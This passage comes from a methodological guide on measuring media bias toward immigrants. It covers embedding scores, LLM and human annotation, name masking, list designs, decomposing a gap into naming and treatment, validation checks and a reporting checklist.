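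Spinde and colleagues' best example of a difference was "nut", which was near words for food in HuffPost and near "horrid" and "hater" in Breitbart. Of the 1,000 words that were furthest from their counterparts, 387 were names and 59 were abbreviations or noise. They judged 172 of the remaining 554, or 31%, to be potentially biased, though in their conclusion they report about 25%, which doesn't fit these counts. They didn't judge a random sample of words in the same way, so it is unclear whether 31% is high.

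In a narrower and more promising version, a researcher lists the words nearest to each group name in every source and compares the lists. This takes little time and may reveal attributes that no published list contains. "Immigrants" was among the words whose neighbours differed most noticeably between the two outlets.

Counting words can do the same job without embeddings. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, looked for words that students used unusually often when reviewing female or male computer science professors. They balanced the amount of text about women and men and corrected for testing thousands of words. Students used "caring", "rude" and "disorganized" more often for women, and "brilliant", "arrogant" and "practical" more often for men. The program also grouped the words into labelled clusters, but a person still has to decide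 whether "caring" is a compliment or a stereotype.

Some stereotypes take a whole sentence to express. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, Chausson and Ross (2026) grouped tweets by community and subject, then asked a language model for the main opinions and accusations in 30 tweets at a time. They merged different wordings of the same claim, partly by hand, and ended up with 594 claims about the 2020 US election and a record of which communities made them. A similar list of claims about immigration could include "immigrants take our jobs", which contains no obviously unpleasant word.

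### Judging each mention in context

Even with better attribute words, word vectors can't distinguish a sentence that condemns attacks on a group from one that accuses the group of attacks. That requires a person to read the sentence or a model to process it as a whole.

Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, used a trained language model instead of attribute words to measure the tone of about 200,000 congressional speeches on immigration. Five research assistants labelled thousands of passages as pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral, and the team trained the model on these labels. The average tone in Congress was negative until the 1940s and has been positive in nearly every session since the early 1950s. Republicans in recent years were about as negative as the average member was in the 1920s.

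The model's tone labels were right only 65% of the time, although it rarely confused pro-immigration passages with anti-immigration ones. The human labels alone showed very similar trends, which is better evidence for the result than the accuracy figure. The task was also hard for people, whose agreement on tone was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Large language models can now do this from written instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three human coders the same instructions for 14 political science tasks of 100 texts each. *Framing Migration* (2025) had models and two people label 100 statements from the UK Parliament as showing solidarity with migrants, opposition to them, both or neither. The table shows agreement on the same kind of scale, from chance to perfect.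 It omits Mistral 7B, an older and weaker model that both studies tried.

| Task | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| *Framing Migration*, all four labels | 0.42 | 0.35 and 0.69 |
| *Framing Migration*, solidarity or opposition only | 0.69 | 0.56 and 0.93 |

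Models therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagreed most about the texts that people disagreed about. After the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level. The three researchers did the human coding themselves, without training or discussion, so a trained team would probably set a higher standard.

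Good average agreement isn't enough for comparing sources, because a judge's errors can differ between them. If a judge labels mentions as hostile or not, then

measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 10% of mentions are hostile in both newspaper A and newspaper B, and the judge catches 80% of them. If it wrongly labels 5% of the other mentions as hostile in A and 15% in B, the measured shares are 12.5% and 21.5%, even though the newspapers are equally hostile. A researcher who has estimated both rates from hand-labelled mentions in each newspaper can undo the error:

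true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) provides a real case of conflicting rankings, in comments on German political parties' TikTok videos. All four sets of model labels showed more anti-immigrant comments under videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU than under those from the far-right AfD. Crowdworkers' labels for 5,000 comments showed roughly equal rates across the parties, between 19% and 26%. The crowdworkers may have been wrong, but using only one kind of judge would have hidden the conflict.

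Checking the judge properly costs money. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) recommends combining model labels with a limited set of expert labels, and used around 2,000 itself. In the wider project, experts cost over €29,000 for about 3,500 passages. A comparison of two newspapers may need fewer expert labels.

### Hiding or swapping the group's name

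The main objection to these judges is that they may label a sentence based on the group's name instead of the sentence as a whole. If a model labels a neutral sentence as hostile because it contains "alien", the study is again measuring the source's choice of words.

Card and colleagues' results show why this is a concern. They fitted a simpler model to their classifier's labels to see which words best predicted them. For 1935 to 1972, "alien", "aliens" and "illegal" predicted an anti-immigration label, while "migrant" and "migrants" predicted a pro-immigration one. Hostile speakers may have preferred "alien", or the classifier may have treated the word itself as hostile, and the word list doesn't show which.

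Changing only the name in a sentence can change how a model judges it. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models how each sentence portrayed the person named. The answers should have been the same for every name, but some changed with the name in all seven models. The models were more favourable to politicians on the left and in the centre than to those on the far right, and the larger models showed stronger biases. Using fictional names reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. These models are now old, and the names belonged to individuals, so the study shows that names can affect the answers but not how large the effect is for "immigrant" and "alien" today.

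*Poli-Bias* (2026), a more recent study of how language models treat international conflicts, found a smaller effect when it replaced country names with placeholders before a model scored the texts. Fictional countries served as a control, because hiding their names removes no real-world associations. With Claude as the judge, hiding the names lowered the average score by 0.25 points for real countries and 0.05 for fictional ones, and the scores with and without names agreed almost perfectly. The placeholders also introduced a bias with another judge, GLM-4.7, which favoured one of the two placeholder labels.

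Hiding the name can also be part of the measure itself. For a separate analysis of dehumanizing language, Card and colleagues replaced each mention of immigrants with a blank and had a language model estimate how likely various words were to fill it. Words for animals fit well in "the tendency of ___ to flock together", for example. The estimates correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of whether an animal word would be plausible. By this measure, Republicans used more dehumanizing metaphors than Democrats in the past two decades. Because the model didn't see the names, differences in what the parties call immigrants can't directly explain the result. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak used large language models to look for similar metaphors in 400,000 US tweets.

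A researcher comparing newspapers can combine these ideas. For a few hundred mentions from each newspaper, the judge labels the original sentence, a version with the whole name hidden, and a version with another name in its place. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Version of the sentence | Hostile in A | Hostile in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
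| name hidden | 11% | 22% | 11 points |
| every name changed to "immigrant" | 11% | 23% | 12 points |
| every name changed to "illegal alien" | 19% | 31% | 12 points |

Changing only the group's name in A's sentences to "illegal alien" raises A's hostile share from 12% to 19%, so the name affects the judge's ratings. But B's hostile share is still 11 or 12 points higher when both newspapers' sentences get the same treatment, which means the name explains only part of the original gap.

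A swapped-in name has to fit the sentence. "Illegal alien" would be false in a sentence about naturalized citizens, and Elbouanani and colleagues dropped sentences where a new name would create such errors. Hiding the name of an uncontroversial group, such as commuters, in other sentences shows how much the placeholder alone affects the judge. The researcher can also ask the judge to guess the hidden name. If it guesses correctly far more often than chance, the rest of the sentence gives the name away.

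A study may count the choice of name as part of the portrayal, so a judge's reaction to the name isn't always a mistake. The instructions should say whether the name counts, and the study should report the results with and without the name.

Masking also leaves the writing style unchanged. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, found that models wrongly associated African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, and simple writing with support for marijuana. A tabloid and a broadsheet differ in style regardless of their stance on immigrants, which is another reason to check the judge separately in each source.

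### Deciding what counts as hostile

All of these methods depend on a separate judgment about what counts as a bad thing to say about a group. In SentProp, people make that judgment when they choose the seed words, and in the clustering methods, they make it when they read the output. With a language model, the judgment comes from the instructions or, if those are vague, from whatever standard the model learned in training.

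Reasonable people can disagree about the standard. Card and colleagues defined a pro-immigration tone as valuing immigrants and favouring less restricted immigration. A senator who praised immigrants but wanted to admit fewer would fit neither side. They also treated language that portrays immigrants as victims as positive, though someone else might find it condescending. The form of the question also affects the result. In the TikTok study, splitting one question about anti-immigrant content into two narrower ones lowered the measured rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for every party.

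It therefore makes sense to have coders with different views on immigration apply the written definition to the same sentences before the main study. Some disputes will disappear when the researcher clarifies the wording. For the rest, Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, once counting every disputed text as part of the category and once counting none. If 9% of mentions in newspaper A are clearly hostile and another 4% are disputed, its hostile share is between 9% and 13%. If the figures for newspaper B are 22% and 8%, its share is between 22% and 30%. B is then more hostile than A however the disputes are settled.

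## Comparing sources that have different lists

When each newspaper has its own list of names for the same group, their scores can differ because of the lists as well as the texts. How much the lists matter depends on how the researcher combines several names into one score for each source.

The invented sources L and R show this. Earlier they differed only in how often they used each name. Suppose they now also write differently around the names:

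| Source | "immigrant": usage share | "immigrant": score | "alien": usage share | "alien": score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90% | +0.02 | 10% | −0.10 |
| R | 30% | 0.00 | 70% | −0.14 |

As before, a higher score means that a name lies closer to pleasant words.

### List designs

The same texts give gaps from −0.02 to −0.16, depending on which of four designs the researcher uses and, for the union of all names, on how the researcher weights them:

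| Design | L | R | R minus L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common list ("immigrant" only) | +0.020 | 0.000 | −0.020 |
| Union of all names, equal weights | −0.040 | −0.070 | −0.030 |
| Union of all names, usage weights | +0.008 | −0.098 | −0.106 |
| A separate list for each source (its main name) | +0.020 | −0.140 | −0.160 |
| All names merged into one token | about +0.01 | about −0.11 | about −0.12 |

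Using a common list for every source removes differences between lists, but it measures only how each source writes about the people it calls immigrants. It leaves out what R writes about the people R calls aliens, who make up 70% of its references. This design suits a narrow question about one name.

The union is a single list of every name that any source uses. Equal weights don't reflect how often each source uses a name, as in the earlier example. They also make the score depend on trivial choices, such as whether to list a plural separately. If the researcher added "aliens" as a third entry with the same score, L's score would fall from −0.04 to −0.06 even though its texts hadn't changed. Weighting each name by how often the source uses it solves both problems.

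With separate lists, the gap depends on the cutoff for including a name, which in the table is half of a source's references. Lowering the cutoff to a quarter would add "immigrant" to R's list. With equal weights, R would then score −0.07, and the gap would shrink from −0.16 to −0.09. If each list instead held every name its source uses, weighted by usage, the result would match that of the usage-weighted union, since a name that a source never uses has no weight. Once the search for names is finished, there is little reason to prefer separate lists.

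Merging gives frequent names more weight without any extra calculation, and it lets names too rare to have their own vectors contribute. Merging also reduces the distortion from word frequency, because the merged word is equally common in two sources that mention the group equally often. What it hides is whether a gap comes from the names or from the text around them. (The merged figures rest on the same assumptions about the two names' vectors as the earlier example.)

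For most comparisons, the usage-weighted union is the best main result and the merged version is a useful check on it.

### Is it circular to add hostile names?

If a researcher looks for insults in R, adds "alien" to the list and then reports that R is hostile, they seem to have built that result into the list. The usual reply is that R's writers chose the word, so leaving it out would remove part of what the study is meant to measure.

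Which side is right depends on why the researcher put the name on the list. If the researcher added "alien" because it sounds hostile, the objection holds, since an equally common friendly name would have been left off. If the researcher added it because nearly all its uses refer to the group, "alien" could still get a good score, because the score comes from the words around it.

Circularity can also arise when the list of names and the list of attribute words overlap. If "illegal" is one of the unpleasant attribute words and "illegal immigrant" is one of the names, the name may look hostile in any newspaper. The researcher should drop attribute words that form part of a name.

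Another risk is that someone who expects R to be hostile will search it harder for names. One test is to shuffle the articles between the two newspapers at random, then repeat the search for names and the scoring. The gap should be close to zero, and if it persists over several shuffles, it must come from the procedure.

Even a fair list doesn't settle whether the choice of name should count as bias. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that bias is always relative to a reference, meaning the associations that would count as unbiased, and that a study has to state its reference. One reasonable reference here is how favourably L portrays immigrants overall, which makes R's bias the whole gap of −0.106. Another is how favourably L writes around the same name, which makes R's bias much smaller. Splitting the gap gives readers both figures.

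### Splitting the gap into naming and treatment

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 for comparing rates such as death rates. One population may have a higher death rate than another because more of its members are old or because people of the same age die more often, and Kitagawa's formula separates these two effects. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method for wage gaps, based on regression. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) reports that neither knew of Kitagawa's work and shows that her method is a special case of theirs.

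For newspapers, the names take the place of age groups, and the scores take the place of death rates. A cosine score isn't a rate, but the arithmetic works for any weighted average. If *p* is a name's usage share and *s* is its score, then

naming difference = sum over names of (p in R − p in L) × average of s in L and R

treatment difference = sum over names of (s in R − s in L) × average of p in L and R

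For L and R, the steps are:

1. Compute the totals. L scores 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = +0.008, and R scores 0.3 × 0.00 + 0.7 × (−0.14) = −0.098. The gap is −0.106.
2. Average each name's score over the two sources. This gives +0.01 for "immigrant" and −0.12 for "alien".
3. Multiply these averages by the differences in usage share. "Immigrant" gives −0.6 × 0.01 = −0.006 and "alien" gives 0.6 × (−0.12) = −0.072, so the naming difference is −0.078.
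4. Average each name's usage share. This gives 60% for "immigrant" and 40% for "alien".
5. Multiply these averages by the differences in score. "Immigrant" gives 0.6 × (−0.02) = −0.012 and "alien" gives 0.4 × (−0.04) = −0.016, so the treatment difference is −0.028.
6. Check that the two parts add up to the gap: −0.078 − 0.028 = −0.106.

About three-quarters of the gap therefore comes from R's choice of names.

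In the third step, R's rare use of "immigrant" appears to matter little only because the name's score is near zero. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a reference score from each word's score before breaking down the difference between texts word by word. With the midpoint of the two totals, −0.045, as the reference, "immigrant" contributes −0.033 to the naming difference and "alien" contributes −0.045. The sum is still −0.078.

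### Choosing a reference source

Averaging is a compromise between two other versions of the calculation, each of which uses one source's scores to value the difference in names:

| Scores used for naming | Shares used for treatment | Naming difference | Treatment difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | R | −0.072 | −0.034 |
| R | L | −0.084 | −0.022 |
| average | average | −0.078 | −0.028 |

All three versions support the same conclusion here, but this isn't guaranteed. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. With ordinary linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one of the two parts of the gap in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant in only two. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality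 was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. The patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to that gap with women as the reference and took 0.7 points off it with men as the reference, although the second figure could be due to chance.

The same can happen with names. Suppose R used "immigrant" mainly in crime stories, with a score of −0.10, and "alien" mainly in dry legal reports, with a score of −0.04. The naming difference would be −0.072 by L's scores and +0.036 by R's. The average, −0.018, would hide that the sources differ in which name goes with worse coverage. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists several other compromises, including weighting by group size. For newspapers, that would give more weight to the larger one's scores.

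A name that one source never uses has no score there, so the researcher has to assume one. Newspapers A and B from the earlier example had a gap of −0.049 on four names, and A never used "alien" for people. If the researcher assumes that "alien" would score −0.09 in A, as it did in B, the naming difference is −0.0485 and the treatment difference is −0.0005. If the researcher assumes a score of zero, the naming difference is −0.040 and the treatment difference is −0.009. Most of the gap comes from naming under both assumptions, but the study should state which one it used.

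### Limits of the split with cosine scores

Training a separate embedding for each source can distort the treatment difference. *Content vs. Form* (2026) uses Kitagawa's approach to study why students from different social backgrounds get different marks for essays. It separates content from style, and adds a third part for graders who would mark the same essay differently. Separately trained embeddings can differ as these graders do. Suppose every word in R's embedding, even "table", lies 0.02 closer to the unpleasant words than it does in L's. The naming difference stays the same, but the shift contributes −0.02 to the treatment difference of −0.028, so only −0.008 is real. Subtracting the average score of randomly chosen words in each embedding removes this uniform shift.

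Word frequency causes a subtler error. "Immigrant" may score lower in R partly because R uses the word less often, in which case the formula counts an effect of R's naming habits as a difference in treatment. Researchers can partly correct for this by randomly deleting mentions of each name from the source that uses it more, until the counts match, and then retraining the embeddings. They take the scores from the new embeddings but keep the original usage shares as weights.

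The split also requires undivided scores, so it doesn't work for the WEAT effect size, whose denominator changes with the names on the list. If the study compares immigrants with citizens, the researcher can split the gap for each group and subtract one set of results from the other.

A more basic limit is that an embedding's representation of a name depends only on the words around it. Suppose a researcher randomly divides L's articles into two halves and changes two-thirds of the mentions of "immigrant" to "alien" in one half, so that it uses the names in R's proportions. That half's score for "alien" rises from −0.10 to about zero, because most of those mentions now come from friendlier sentences. The total is +0.008 in both halves, so the gap is zero. Yet the formula gives a naming difference of −0.041 and a treatment difference of +0.041, as if the writers in one half had chosen a hostile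 name and then used it in kind sentences. When the two parts have opposite signs, the total is safer to interpret than either part, but it also does not capture any insult that readers hear in "alien" itself.

The split also doesn't predict what would happen if R's editors banned "alien". *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to health surveys, points out that the method makes no assumption about what causes what. After a ban, R might print the same crime stories using "immigrant" instead, and the score for "immigrant" would then fall.

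Finally, each part needs its own interval, which the researcher can get by recomputing the shares, scores and both differences in every resample of the articles. In the earlier example, the margin for a gap was ±0.025. With that much noise, a treatment difference of −0.028 would be hard to tell from zero.

### Checking the scores against readers

The split takes the scores as given, so a study also needs evidence that they reflect what the newspapers convey. Bommasani and Liang borrow eight criteria from the social sciences. In a comparison of newspapers, they amount to these questions:

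| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores for obvious cases look right? |
| Content validity | Does the formula match the study's definition of bias? |
| Convergent validity | Do other credible measures of the same bias agree? |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts, such as survey answers? |
| Hypothesis validity | Can the scores help answer a research question? |
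| Consequential validity | Does using the measure have good effects? |
| Agreement between raters | Do people who judge the same passages agree? |
| Sensitivity | Do the scores survive changes to lists and settings? |

Face validity is the weakest of these because people can explain away a surprising score. When librarians scored as male-leaning in Wikipedia, Bommasani and Liang reasoned that Wikipedia's articles on librarians mostly cover holders of senior posts, who were historically men. That may be true, but such explanations make the test hard to fail. Checking content validity can expose real errors. Bommasani and Liang found that one published measure adds a word's associations with men and women when it should subtract one from the other.

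Their own measure still worked well when they shortened its word lists at random, but this kind of test can't show whether a name was missing from the full lists.

The most direct check is to ask people. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, a 2025 paper in *Computational Communication Research*, did this for German news about Italians, to test whether readers pick up the indirect associations that embeddings detect. For example, one sentence might mention an Italian actor while another, elsewhere in the corpus, calls an actor's performance admirable.

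The researchers assembled three sets of 347 sentence pairs, one linking Italians indirectly with admiration, one with fear and one with neither. They removed all existing mentions of Italians from a large news corpus, inserted one set at a time, and trained 100 embeddings for each. The typical scores came out in the expected order, though the neutral and admiring sets overlapped. Then 1,937 people each read 50 of the sentences and rated how the text portrayed Italians. Compared with readers of the neutral sentences, readers of the fear sentences found the portrayal clearly more negative, and readers of the admiring sentences found it more positive. Contrary to prediction, the admiring sentences didn't make Italians seem less frightening than the neutral ones did.

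This is good evidence that an embedding can detect a strong difference that readers also notice. However, the researchers selected the sentences to differ, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how large a difference in score has to be for readers to notice it. The experiment also used the same name for the group throughout, so it supports the scores for treatment but provides no evidence about naming.

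A study of two newspapers can use a simpler version. The researcher randomly selects passages that mention the group, hides which newspaper they came from, and asks people how favourably each passage portrays the group. Some raters see the original name and others see a blank. If the newspapers' ratings differ when the name is blank, the difference comes from the surrounding text. Any extra difference when the name is visible includes the insult that embeddings don't capture. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 200 passages from each newspaper give a margin of about 0.2 points for the difference. The researcher can also average the ratings separately for each name in each newspaper, because ratings and embeddings could put two newspapers in the same order by chance but are less likely to do so with eight averages.

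The instructions affect these ratings. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for "linguistic bias" on a six-point scale, using one of three definitions. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Even people given the same definition agreed poorly about individual articles (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). A validation study therefore needs averages over many passages and raters, and instructions that specify whether the group's name counts. Using language models instead of people would not solve the problem, because the four tested in this study were generally more sensitive to the definition than people were.

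### Known differences, outside data and other methods

Another check is to measure sources whose differences are already known. If the expected difference is uncertain, as in the news study by Spliethöver and colleagues, a surprising score may mean that either the measure or the expectation is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a difference, as in the German experiment. They can add hostile sentences about the group to a random half of one newspaper's articles and check that the score falls.

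Outside data help validate scores only if the texts ought to match those data. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* points out that a study meant to show that newspapers misrepresent immigrants can't validate its scores by comparing them with facts about immigrants. Surveys of a newspaper's readers may be more suitable, but readers don't always share the newspaper's views.

Trends over time make outside data look like better evidence for a measure than they are. Bommasani and Liang compared gender bias scores for 104 occupations with US employment figures. Across the decades of the 20th century, their measure correlated with the figures at 0.83 and the WEAT at 0.71. Across occupations in recent data, the correlations were only 0.42 for their measure and 0.51 for the WEAT. Hemmatian and colleagues found a similar pattern in ISAAC, their Reddit corpus. From 2007 to 2023, the yearly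 tone of posts about sexuality correlated at 0.71 with support for same-sex marriage in Gallup polls, but the year-to-year changes correlated at −0.08. Two series that both rise for 17 years will correlate even if nothing else connects them, so year-to-year changes or differences between places are harder tests.

The remaining check is whether different methods agree. Hemmatian and colleagues ran three sentiment tools on the same 60,551 posts:

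| Tool | How it works | Posts labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | dictionary developed on film reviews | 20.3% |
| VADER | rules and a dictionary for social media | 35.1% |
| Stanza | neural network | 64.0% |

A study could call a community mostly negative or not depending on whether it used TextBlob, VADER or Stanza. Adjusting for each tool's general leaning improved agreement only slightly, so the tools also disagreed about which posts were more negative. The average of all three was moderately reliable (0.63 out of 1). TextBlob and VADER agreed more with each other than with Stanza, probably because both rely on dictionaries. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, since similar methods can make the same mistakes.

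To compare two newspapers, A and B, a researcher should run every tool on both and report each result. If all the tools put B below A, the differences between their percentages matter less. Combining an embedding score, a count of nearby words and blind human ratings makes the comparison stronger, because these methods are less likely to fail for the same reason.

### A reporting checklist

The table lists what authors should report and what reviewers can check. A reviewer with little time can start with the usage shares and scores, which are enough to recompute the totals and the split.

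| Authors report | Reviewers check |
|---|---|
| Who belongs to the group, and what would count as an unbiased source | Do the conclusions keep to that group and that reference? |
| The sources, the years, and the rule for quotations and agency copy | Did any source change its style rules during the period? |
| Every group name and attribute word, and why each is on its list | Does a word appear in both kinds of list? Did every source get the same search? |
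| Coverage in each source, with an interval, from a fresh sample | Is the coverage gap within a limit that the authors set in advance? |
| Each name's count, usage share and score in each source | Do the shares and scores reproduce the totals? |
| Joined phrases, sorted meanings and training settings | Does every listed name have a vector in every source that uses it? |
| The list design and weights, and when the authors chose them | Do the other designs give a gap in the same direction? |
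| The undivided gap and the effect size, with intervals from resampled articles | Is the gap larger than the noise? |
| Naming and treatment differences with each source as the reference | Do the signs agree? What did the authors assume about names that one source lacks? |
| Results with other defensible lists and with each name left out | Does one name produce the whole result? |
| Every validation test, including failures, with the raters' instructions and agreement | Did the raters know the outlet? Did the instructions say whether the name counts? |
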